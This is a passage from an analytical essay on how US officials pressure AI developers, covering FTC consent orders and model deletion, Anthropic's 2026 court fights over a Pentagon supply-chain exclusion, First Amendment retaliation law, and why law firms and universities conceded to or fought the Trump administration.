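These terms are far more specific than anything the FTC has publicly asked of a developer. No American law required a frontier developer to have a committee that could stop a release, but the states obtained that requirement through negotiation. They had good legal grounds because OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and safety is part of that purpose. An attorney general could hardly have demanded the same terms from Google.

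The terms may restrain OpenAI less than they appear to. They allow most of the nonprofit's directors to sit on the company's board too, so the directors largely supervise themselves. The committee can stop a release but is not required to. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did badly in safety tests, as Walker reported, but the company's managers might have done that without the committee.

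Agreeing to terms with one set of officials did not protect OpenAI from other officials, or from claims under different laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

### Orders that can last 20 years

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company also broke a more specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers in court. So the FTC often relies on a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Each violation of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000, and a violation that affects millions of users can become very expensive.

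Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, or about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The new 20-year order also created an independent privacy committee on the board, required privacy reviews of new products, and made Mark Zuckerberg certify every quarter that Facebook was complying. He could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.

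A similar order could require an AI developer to report serious incidents, review each new model before release and have outsiders check its safeguards. Those requirements would affect how the company operates much more than a fine would. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a 20-year order would last about four times as long as the company has existed. Rules written for today's chatbots might soon make little sense.

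A consent order also gives officials a reason to keep asking questions. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the FTC sent the company more than 350 requests under an existing privacy order, according to a 2023 report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The committee staff called this harassment and objected to the agency's questions about journalists. The FTC had reason for concern, since Twitter had paid $150 million in May 2022 for breaking an earlier version of the order, and many of its privacy and security staff had since left. In November 2023, a judge refused to end the order.

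The government can also withdraw its orders. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews, on the grounds that people could use it to write fake ones. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review orders that burden AI innovation. A developer might therefore accept strict terms, hoping that friendlier officials will remove them.

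### Deleting a model

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete data they obtained unlawfully and also the models they built with it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the models and most of the benefit.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users to collect their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
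| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition | Models built with users' photos and videos |
| WW International, 2022 | Its diet app collected children's data without parents' permission | The data and algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, 2023 | It let staff watch customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
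| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its facial recognition wrongly marked shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms built with them |

Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest its case, and the others settled, so no court has had to decide whether the FTC could force a frontier developer to delete a general-purpose model. The systems in those cases were also fairly narrow. A facial recognition model built from one app's photos depends heavily on those photos, whereas unlawfully obtained files might make up a tiny part of a large language model's training data. Removing their influence from a finished model is difficult, so a developer might have to retrain it without them.

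Having to delete a model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Anthropic earned about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that came from a model it had to delete, and a replacement took three months, it would lose about $8.4 billion in sales, plus the cost of training. Customers who moved to a rival in the meantime might not return. An order covering everything "derived from" the data could also reach later models, because developers often use one model's output to help train the next.

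A court might consider deleting a model disproportionate if the unlawful data had made little difference to it. But even a small chance of deletion could make a developer much more willing to settle. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles when it sued OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors shows how a developer can pay to avoid this. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. That is about 1 per cent of the cash it held a year later. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete any of its models.

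## When do courts stop this kind of pressure?

Anthropic won one lawsuit against the US government in August 2026 and lost another in September, although both arose from the same contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down most of the actions officials had taken against the company, but an appeals court in Washington let the Department of War keep Claude out of its supply chain.

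Both courts had to decide whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, whether they owed the company a chance to respond before they acted, and whether Congress had given them the power they used. The law on speech developed partly through cases in which officials pressured one party to silence another.

### Pressure on a third party

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books and magazines. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it objected to, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer would visit a distributor to ask what he had done about them. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned his copies to the publishers.

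Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The distributor had a legal right to ignore the notices, but the Court recognised that few people would ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats". It also let the publishers sue, even though the commission had written only to the distributor. An AI developer could rely on both points if officials pressed its bank or cloud provider.

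The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises insurers and banks, was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of the policies broke state law. The NRA said that after a school shooting in Florida in February 2018, Vullo told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. That April, she urged insurers and banks to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies paid a total of about $13 million in fines and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance in New York, including lawful policies.

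All nine justices agreed that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group, urge others to avoid it and enforce the law against its insurers, but she may not threaten to use her powers against those insurers to punish or suppress the group's speech. The plaintiff must show that someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as such a threat. Courts commonly look at four things, none of which is decisive alone. The table applies them to Hegseth's post of 27 February and to the department's inquiries about Claude that an investor described to Anthropic's finance chief.

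| What courts consider | Hegseth's post | The reported inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | An order, "effective immediately" | Questions |
| Power over the recipient | The department chooses its contractors | The same, if the company sells to the department |
| Whether the recipient felt threatened | Contractors began reassessing their use of Claude | Companies grew worried, according to Rao |
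| Mention of consequences | Implied loss of military business | None reported |

The post looks like coercion in every respect. The inquiries are a closer case, though a judge would consider that Hegseth had just announced a boycott.

Lower courts have also applied these rules to pressure on payment companies. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a sheriff urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving a website that carried sex advertisements. Both stopped within days, and an appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop pressing them. In the Anthropic case, EFF's *amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026) cites this decision.

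A plaintiff can lose before a court considers whether officials made threats, as happened in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. To get an injunction, they had to show that a particular official's pressure would probably soon cause a platform to restrict their posts, and that an injunction would help. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and had begun doing so before some of the officials contacted them.

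A developer whose bank withdrew a loan could have the same difficulty. Without a letter or a witness, the developer could not show that an official, rather than the bank, had made the decision.

### When officials punish the speaker directly

If officials act against the company themselves, it can bring a retaliation claim, a claim that the government punished it for speech the First Amendment protects. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the test, the company has to prove that:

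1. it engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects;
2. the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing;
3. the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

Agencies have more freedom when they act as employers or customers. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that a county could not drop a rubbish-collection contractor simply for criticising its officials, and that courts should weigh the contractor's speech against the county's legitimate interests as a customer. An agency can therefore sometimes end a company's contract over opinions for which it could not fine the company.

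Due process can protect a company even if nobody meant to punish its speech. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk that officials will make a mistake without hearing from it, and the government's reasons for acting quickly. Damage to a company's reputation requires a hearing only if the company also loses a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts.

Winning on procedure may not help a company much. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". But it left the designation in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon.

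The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it exceeds the agency's legal powers, violates a required procedure or lacks a genuine explanation. The decision must generally be final and have legal consequences. An official's hint to a bank would usually be hard to challenge under this law, because the official could say that the agency hadn't made a decision.

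### What Anthropic won in San Francisco

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March 2026. It needed two because Congress requires challenges to section 4713 exclusions to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin could consider the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation.

Lin blocked all three on 26 March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) also barred officials from issuing guidance to carry them out. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100. Lin delayed the order for a week, giving the government time to seek emergency help from a higher court. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

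On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

The government argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no protected speech. Lin answered that the proper limits on military AI were a matter of public concern even when they came up in a negotiation. She also cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a group's business relationships. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker.

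Lin relied heavily on officials' own words to decide why they had acted. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In his risk memo for the department, Emil Michael wrote that the danger had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is unusually direct evidence, because officials cited the company's public statements as a reason for punishing it.

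The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after it rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years while granting it high security clearances, and had not called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In one filing, the government also said it feared that Anthropic might tamper with a future model, a concern that would have remained even if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

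Lin found that the ordinary retaliation test applied because a government-wide ban and a boycott go far beyond what a customer does. She added that Anthropic would also win under the more flexible test for contractors. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

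On due process, Lin found that officials had shown no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. An earlier hearing could have made a difference, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch off Claude on military systems. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that its reputation had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

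She also found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, which did not include openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had written that milder measures were unavailable, but the records contained no discussion of any, and his letters to Congress lacked the explanation the law required. The department's reasons seemed like a pretext to Lin. Michael had written the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion, and the government later changed its account of the danger.

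Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that the president exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, because the company had not supported it well enough. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated one statutory claim because the records did not show that they had made final decisions. Four others, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because they had not taken part.

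Like the injunction, the judgment left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and to buy from other developers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thought Lin had gone too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a commander who already depends on Claude, but it does not explain why the government needed to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

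### What it lost in Washington

The Washington court had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. Under the test in its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, Anthropic had to make a strong showing that it would probably win, and the court had to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of interfering in how the military gets AI during a war. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

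On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The argument depended on the word "manipulate" in section 4713, which covers not only sabotage but also the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority used dictionary definitions, in which to manipulate is to arrange or control something skilfully and to deny is to refuse to allow something. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it and denies a use of it. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

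The judges also gave little weight to Anthropic's inability to access military systems. The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges thought the military would need new versions because it cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". They also accepted that milder measures would not be enough. To remove only the risky uses, the department would have had to examine how each of its main contractors used Claude, which would have been slow and expensive, so in their view Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead.

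The majority did not side with the government on every procedural point. It said that even if Hegseth had been wrong to skip advance notice, the mistake no longer mattered, because the department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The court also held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear from Anthropic after the decision. This reasoning is rather generous to the government, since an official who has publicly called a decision final is less likely to change his mind than one who has yet to decide.

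The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that a general word such as "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her reading, the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, and a supplier does not commit such acts by openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat".

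Henderson's reading fits the list of words in the statute better, and it avoids treating an ordinary licensing dispute as a security threat. The majority can fairly answer that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute says "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a broader law. A secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, but if judges accept a short statement of that, the requirement may not restrain him much.

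On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law scholar Kevin Frazier supported part of this argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), writing that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

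The full D.C. Circuit rehears very few cases, but it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse therefore thought the court would probably rehear Anthropic's case. The court had not announced a decision when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated its record in mid-November. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

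### How both rulings can stand

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the court reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, because it can control what Claude does, whatever its motive |
| Why did officials act? | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
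| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Result | Officials may not enforce the measures | The department may keep excluding Claude |

The rulings on the two statutes do not contradict each other. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

The two courts' accounts of the officials' motives are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered Michael's memo. The timing fits both accounts, since Anthropic rejected the contract term and criticised the government in the same public statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term, which supports the government's case. But officials also kept mentioning Anthropic's behaviour in the press, which supports Anthropic's.

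The courts could also both be right, because they reviewed measures of very different breadth, and the contract dispute explains a broad measure less well than a narrow one. A refusal to accept a military contract term is a plausible reason for the military to stop using Claude, even through contractors, but a poor reason for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ban it or for a military caterer to stop using it for email.

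The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the products and services that contractors supply to it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's boycott, so contractors can use Claude in their other business. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again but do not have to. This could change, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment.

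### When an investigation is the punishment

A company can also bring a retaliation claim over an investigation, although courts usually give agencies wide freedom to ask questions. The leading test of such a claim against the FTC involves Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. In November 2023, the group reported that ads on Elon Musk's social network X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers left, and X sued the group.

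In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand. The agency said it was investigating whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts, and it sent demands to other organisations too. It asked Media Matters for a very wide range of material, including financial records and documents from its litigation with X. Media Matters sued, saying the demand punished it for its reporting and had made it avoid some stories.

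Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, in *Media Matters v. FTC*, because she thought the group would probably prove retaliation. She cited the demand's breadth and hostile remarks about the group by people who later took senior jobs at the agency. The FTC argued that Media Matters should wait to challenge the demand until the agency asked a court to enforce it, but Sooknanan found that the demand was already discouraging the group's journalism. In October 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the demand was lawful.

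The Media Matters case gives an AI developer a way to challenge an investigation early, but Media Matters had advantages that a developer might lack. Its reporting was clearly protected speech, and officials had insulted it in public. To challenge the FTC's 2026 demands this way, Anthropic would have to show that its views, not its security incidents, led the agency to act.

### What court protection leaves out

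Even a quick injunction may come too late to keep some customers. Suppose that a fraction h of a company's worried customers leaves each week while a threat remains in force. After t weeks, the fraction still there is

(1 − h)ᵗ.

If a hypothetical 3 per cent leave each week, about 90 per cent will remain after 24 days, the time from Anthropic's lawsuit to the start of Lin's injunction. Only about 42 per cent will remain after 200 days, the time the Washington court took to reach its decision. Winning early therefore mattered much more to Anthropic than winning in August.

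A claim of national security makes early relief less certain. Within two weeks, Lin found that the measures would "cripple" Anthropic, while the Washington judges saw a limited financial risk to one company. Judges have good reason to be cautious, because a mistake could endanger soldiers and because officials may know things that a court doesn't. But officials can use security as an excuse, and a court that defers heavily to them will have trouble telling when they do.

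Both of Anthropic's cases also involved pressure that officials had put in writing. Hegseth and Trump published their threats, which frightened contractors across the country but also gave Lin her best evidence. An official who quietly tells a bank to be careful will reach fewer people and leave much less written evidence. If the Pentagon enforced the boycott quietly, through its choice of contractors, Anthropic might never hear about the customers it lost. *Murthy* makes cases about quiet pressure even harder.

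A court also cannot order customers to come back. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require contractors to stop entirely, but a cautious one might think that simpler than keeping Claude out of only its military work.

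Companies will also struggle to recover the money they lost. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them stop an agency's unlawful action but does not provide damages. Suing an official personally is difficult too. The NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, but in July 2025 an appeals court ruled that it could not collect damages from Vullo because the law had not clearly prohibited her conduct in 2018. The Supreme Court's *Vullo* decision should make that defence harder for officials who do the same thing now.

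### Europe and China

In the European Union, a developer would rely less on a retaliation claim than on its rights to a hearing, a reasoned decision and proportionate treatment. It can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision by the European Commission, usually within about two months, and can sue a national government in that country's courts. If officials exclude a company from public contracts for misconduct, EU law lets it show that it has corrected the problem. But EU judges generally review only acts with legal effects, so they may be unable to review an informal warning, as can happen in the United States. Chinese companies can sue officials under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot hear challenges to acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The security review that stopped Meta's purchase of Manus was also final by law.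 A Chinese developer under pressure from the central government therefore has much more reason to negotiate than to sue.

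## Why do some companies give in while others fight?

A court suspended most of the measures against Anthropic in March 2026, but some customers had already pulled back. When executives decide whether to give in to a threat, they don't know how much a court will undo, or how soon. The best natural comparison for Anthropic is a group of large American law firms in 2025. Nine settled with President Trump and four sued, although they all faced much the same threat.

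### A rule for refusing

Let p be the probability that officials carry out a threat, L the company's loss if they do, r the share of that loss that courts will undo, and C the cost of conceding. A company that cares only about money should refuse when

p × L × (1 − r) < C.

In a hypothetical case, a company would lose $3 billion if officials carried out their threat, and it sees an 80 per cent chance that they will. Conceding would cost it $1 billion.

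| Share of the loss that courts undo | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | Concede |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | Concede |
| 70% | $0.72 billion | Refuse |
| 90% | $0.24 billion | Refuse |

The company should refuse rather than concede once it expects courts to undo about 58 per cent of the loss. A good legal case is not enough to meet that threshold if customers leave before the ruling.

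The rule treats a concession as a single payment, but officials who find that a threat works may make another. If each concession brings a further demand of the same size with probability s, the expected total cost of conceding is

C / (1 − s).

At 60 per cent, the $1 billion concession costs $2.5 billion on average, so the company should refuse even if it expects no help from the courts.

Staff and customers who care about the principle may leave a company that gives in, which raises C, while those who mainly want stability may leave one that fights, which raises L.

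A government's threat to drop a supplier is more credible when a rival is ready to take the contract, because the government loses little by carrying it out. A willing rival also makes a company's refusal less likely to prevent the use it objects to. If three other suppliers each independently have an even chance of accepting the government's terms, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will. The government would find it much harder to punish suppliers if they all refused, but competitors who agree in advance on which terms to reject may break competition law.

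### Nine law firms settled and four sued

On 6 March 2025 Trump issued an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The order suspended its lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review their contracts with the firm. It also required government contractors to disclose whether they used Perkins Coie, which was probably the most damaging part, since large federal contractors are the clients such firms want. According to ProPublica, Perkins Coie said in its lawsuit that it began to lose business "within hours".

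Trump issued similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey over the next five weeks. Judge John Bates wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the president had chosen Jenner because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed.

| | Firms that settled | Firms that sued |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey |
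| Already under an order | One of nine | Four of four |
| What they gave | $940 million of free legal work, and promises about diversity policies | Nothing |
| What they got | No order, or the withdrawal of one | Rulings that struck down all four orders |

Of the five firms that received one of these orders, four sued. The other eight settled to avoid getting one, so the totals make it look as though most firms gave in. A firm that only fears an order has nothing definite to challenge in court, which puts it in much the same position as a company whose bank has heard a worrying remark from an official. A threat may therefore be more effective before officials carry it out.

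Paul Weiss was the only firm that settled after receiving an order. It settled on 20 March, eight days after Judge Beryl Howell blocked part of the order against Perkins Coie, so its leaders knew a court might help. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that it could not survive a long dispute. The firm explained that winning would not solve the real problem, because "clients perceived our firm as being persona non grata with the Administration". In terms of the rule, Paul Weiss expected r to be low even if it won.

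Settling also looked cheap. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million of free work over several years, about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $2.6 billion it had earned in 2024. If it expected a fight to cost even 2 per cent of a year's revenue, settling was cheaper. Of the other eight firms that settled, four pledged $100 million each and four pledged $125 million each.

The kind of work a law firm does helps to explain whether it gives in or fights. John Morley, a Yale law professor, told Bloomberg Law (*Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms’ Soft Underbelly*, 2025) that firms such as Paul Weiss and Skadden had built their deal-making practices by hiring star lawyers. Rivals would probably poach those lawyers during a long battle with the president, and the firms could not sue to get them back. Litigation firms have more to gain from fighting, because clients value trial lawyers who are hard to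 intimidate. Matthew Diller of Fordham University told the ABA Journal that firms that fought had won a reputation because "they fight hard and won't be intimidated".

A separate federal investigation explains the split less well. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination laws, demanded information about diversity programmes from 20 firms. Its list included six of the nine firms that settled, but also Perkins Coie and WilmerHale, which fought.

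### How quickly the courts acted

When the orders began, there was no precedent for estimating r. Howell (2025) observed in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no president had ever issued orders like this against a law firm. But the courts moved fast, giving all four firms that sued temporary protection within a week of their orders. WilmerHale had it the day after its order, and the judge in its case thought the firm's "very survival" was "at stake". Between 2 May and 27 June, four different judges struck down the four orders.

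Kirkland, Latham and three other firms settled on 11 April, even though three judges had already blocked parts of three orders. Perhaps they doubted that courts would protect them too, or thought free legal work was worth doing to avoid even a week of frightened clients.

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. On 2 March 2026 it told the appeals court it would drop the cases. It reversed that decision a day later, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard the appeals on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that the panel was expected to rule within weeks and that the government would probably go to the Supreme Court if it lost.

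The government had its best chance of winning on the part of the orders about security clearances, which courts have traditionally left to the president. Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, warned that lawyers elsewhere would have to choose between keeping a clearance and suing the administration. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the ruling against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute. A firm that loses on clearances could lose work that requires access to classified information, even if it wins on everything else.

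### What it cost each side

At least 11 large companies were moving work from law firms that had settled to firms that had fought, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Big Companies Are Running From Law Firms That Caved to Trump*. Some of the companies' top lawyers wondered whether a firm that would not defend itself would stand up for them.

This is easy to overstate. Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher with Jenner & Block in a case about its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, but said it still used Simpson Thacher for other work, according to Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Grapple With the 'Trump Effect'*. Eleven companies are also a small fraction of nine very large firms' clients.

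Lawyers left both firms that gave in and firms that fought. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss in May 2025 to start their own firm, and associates resigned from Skadden in protest. Jeffrey Lowe, who runs a legal recruitment company, told the ABA Journal that partners were also leaving firms that had fought, because they disliked the uncertainty.

Later accounts disagree about how the firms that settled fared. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals* reported little outward sign of any effect on their business about five months after the first deals. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), a critical commentary published in April, points to lost partners and clients. In July, *executive orders*, by Masnick, Cushing and Bode, cited the legal writer David Lat's view that these firms had not done so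 badly. That view carries a little more weight because Masnick repeated it despite being scathing about the settlements. Most likely, the firms lost some talented people and some goodwill by settling but suffered no serious financial damage.

The firms that made deals also couldn't be sure that Trump would leave them alone. Johnson (2025), in *Trump's deals with law firms are like deals 'made with a gun'*, reports that veteran lawyers thought the deals were probably not legally valid. The ethics committee of the District of Columbia Bar then questioned in an opinion whether lawyers could ethically make such agreements. A firm could cite that opinion as a reason to withdraw, but The Bulwark's *Big Law's Big Choice* notes that doing so would invite Trump's anger. The original threat, which Trump could renew at any time, held the firms to the deals more than the contracts did.

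The law firms that made deals with Trump also did not know exactly what they had agreed to do. Most of the deals mentioned uncontroversial causes such as helping veterans. Kirkland then worked on trade deals for the government, as the lobbyist Brian Ballard confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law's Trump Deals Pose Ongoing Risks, Keker Leaders Warn*. In March 2026, three Democrats in Congress wrote to Kirkland that it had admitted to doing free work for federal agencies but would not give details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kirkland Pressed by Democrats on Epshteyn's Role in Trump Deal* (2026). Some of the other firms appeared reluctant to take on conservative causes, and by July 2026 the deals were causing a new dispute with Trump. A vague promise can save a company money if officials never enforce it, but it also lets them decide later what the company must do.

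The firms that fought were not left entirely alone either. In August 2026 the Justice Department renewed its request to remove Susman Godfrey as the American Bar Association's counsel in a related lawsuit, arguing that the firm's lawyers might have to testify, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. That objection is legitimate in some cases, but the request is a nuisance for the firm whatever the motive.

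The government may have gained more from the silence of other firms than from the free work. Reuters reviewed the websites of the 50 highest-earning firms and found that by the end of July 2025, 46 had removed or edited material about diversity and 17 had changed how they described their free work on subjects such as immigration. It also found that far fewer major firms were challenging government policies in court, even after the four victories. But Skadden and Milbank had by then joined cases against the administration despite their settlements.

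### Columbia and Harvard

Two universities made the same choice with much more money at stake. In March 2025 the government cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Two weeks later Columbia accepted many of the government's demands, including changes to campus policing and outside supervision of an academic department. The government restored most of the grants only after Columbia made further concessions in July, when it agreed to pay $221 million and accept an independent monitor.

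Harvard refused a broader set of demands in April 2025, and the government froze $2.2 billion in grants the same day. Harvard sued and won in September, when a judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. The government appealed. Harvard's endowment of more than $50 billion, over three times Columbia's, helped it wait for the ruling, although it ran a deficit that year and had to cut spending.

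But refusing did not prevent further demands. In May 2025 the government tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (FIRE et al., 2026) recounts that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, called that step a warning to all universities. Officials who want to make an example of one institution may carry out a threat even if it hurts them more than that institution's compliance would help them, because they hope that dozens of others will then give in without a fight. A company will therefore underestimate p if it considers only the government's interest in its own case.

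### What Anthropic's refusal suggests

Anthropic would have lost almost no sales by accepting all lawful uses of Claude. It still refused, and within two weeks its finance staff estimated that the government's response could cost it several billion dollars. Its leaders may have doubted that Hegseth would act, expected courts to undo most of the damage, or valued the two exceptions very highly. We can't tell which from the rule, because each would lead to the same decision.

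A fourth explanation is that a company may fight because it expects a concession to lead to more demands. The earlier negotiations give this some support. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the autumn of 2025, and the department then pressed it to drop the last two. Anthropic's leaders had good reason to think that more demands would follow another concession, particularly as "all lawful uses" would have let the department decide on new uses without asking the company.

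Conceding would also have harmed Anthropic in ways that do not appear in its accounts. A company that recruits researchers and wins customers partly through its reputation for caution could lose some of both by abandoning limits it had just defended in public. A developer that had never promised to keep such limits would find the same demand easier to accept. Rivals accepted the department's terms, which limited what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. The department could still use AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to, as far as the law and its agreements with those rivals allowed.

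### When the government needs the company

Officials also have to consider how a threat would hurt the government itself. Trump's order gave agencies six months to replace Claude and demanded Anthropic's help with the changeover. Agencies needed both because they could not easily switch.

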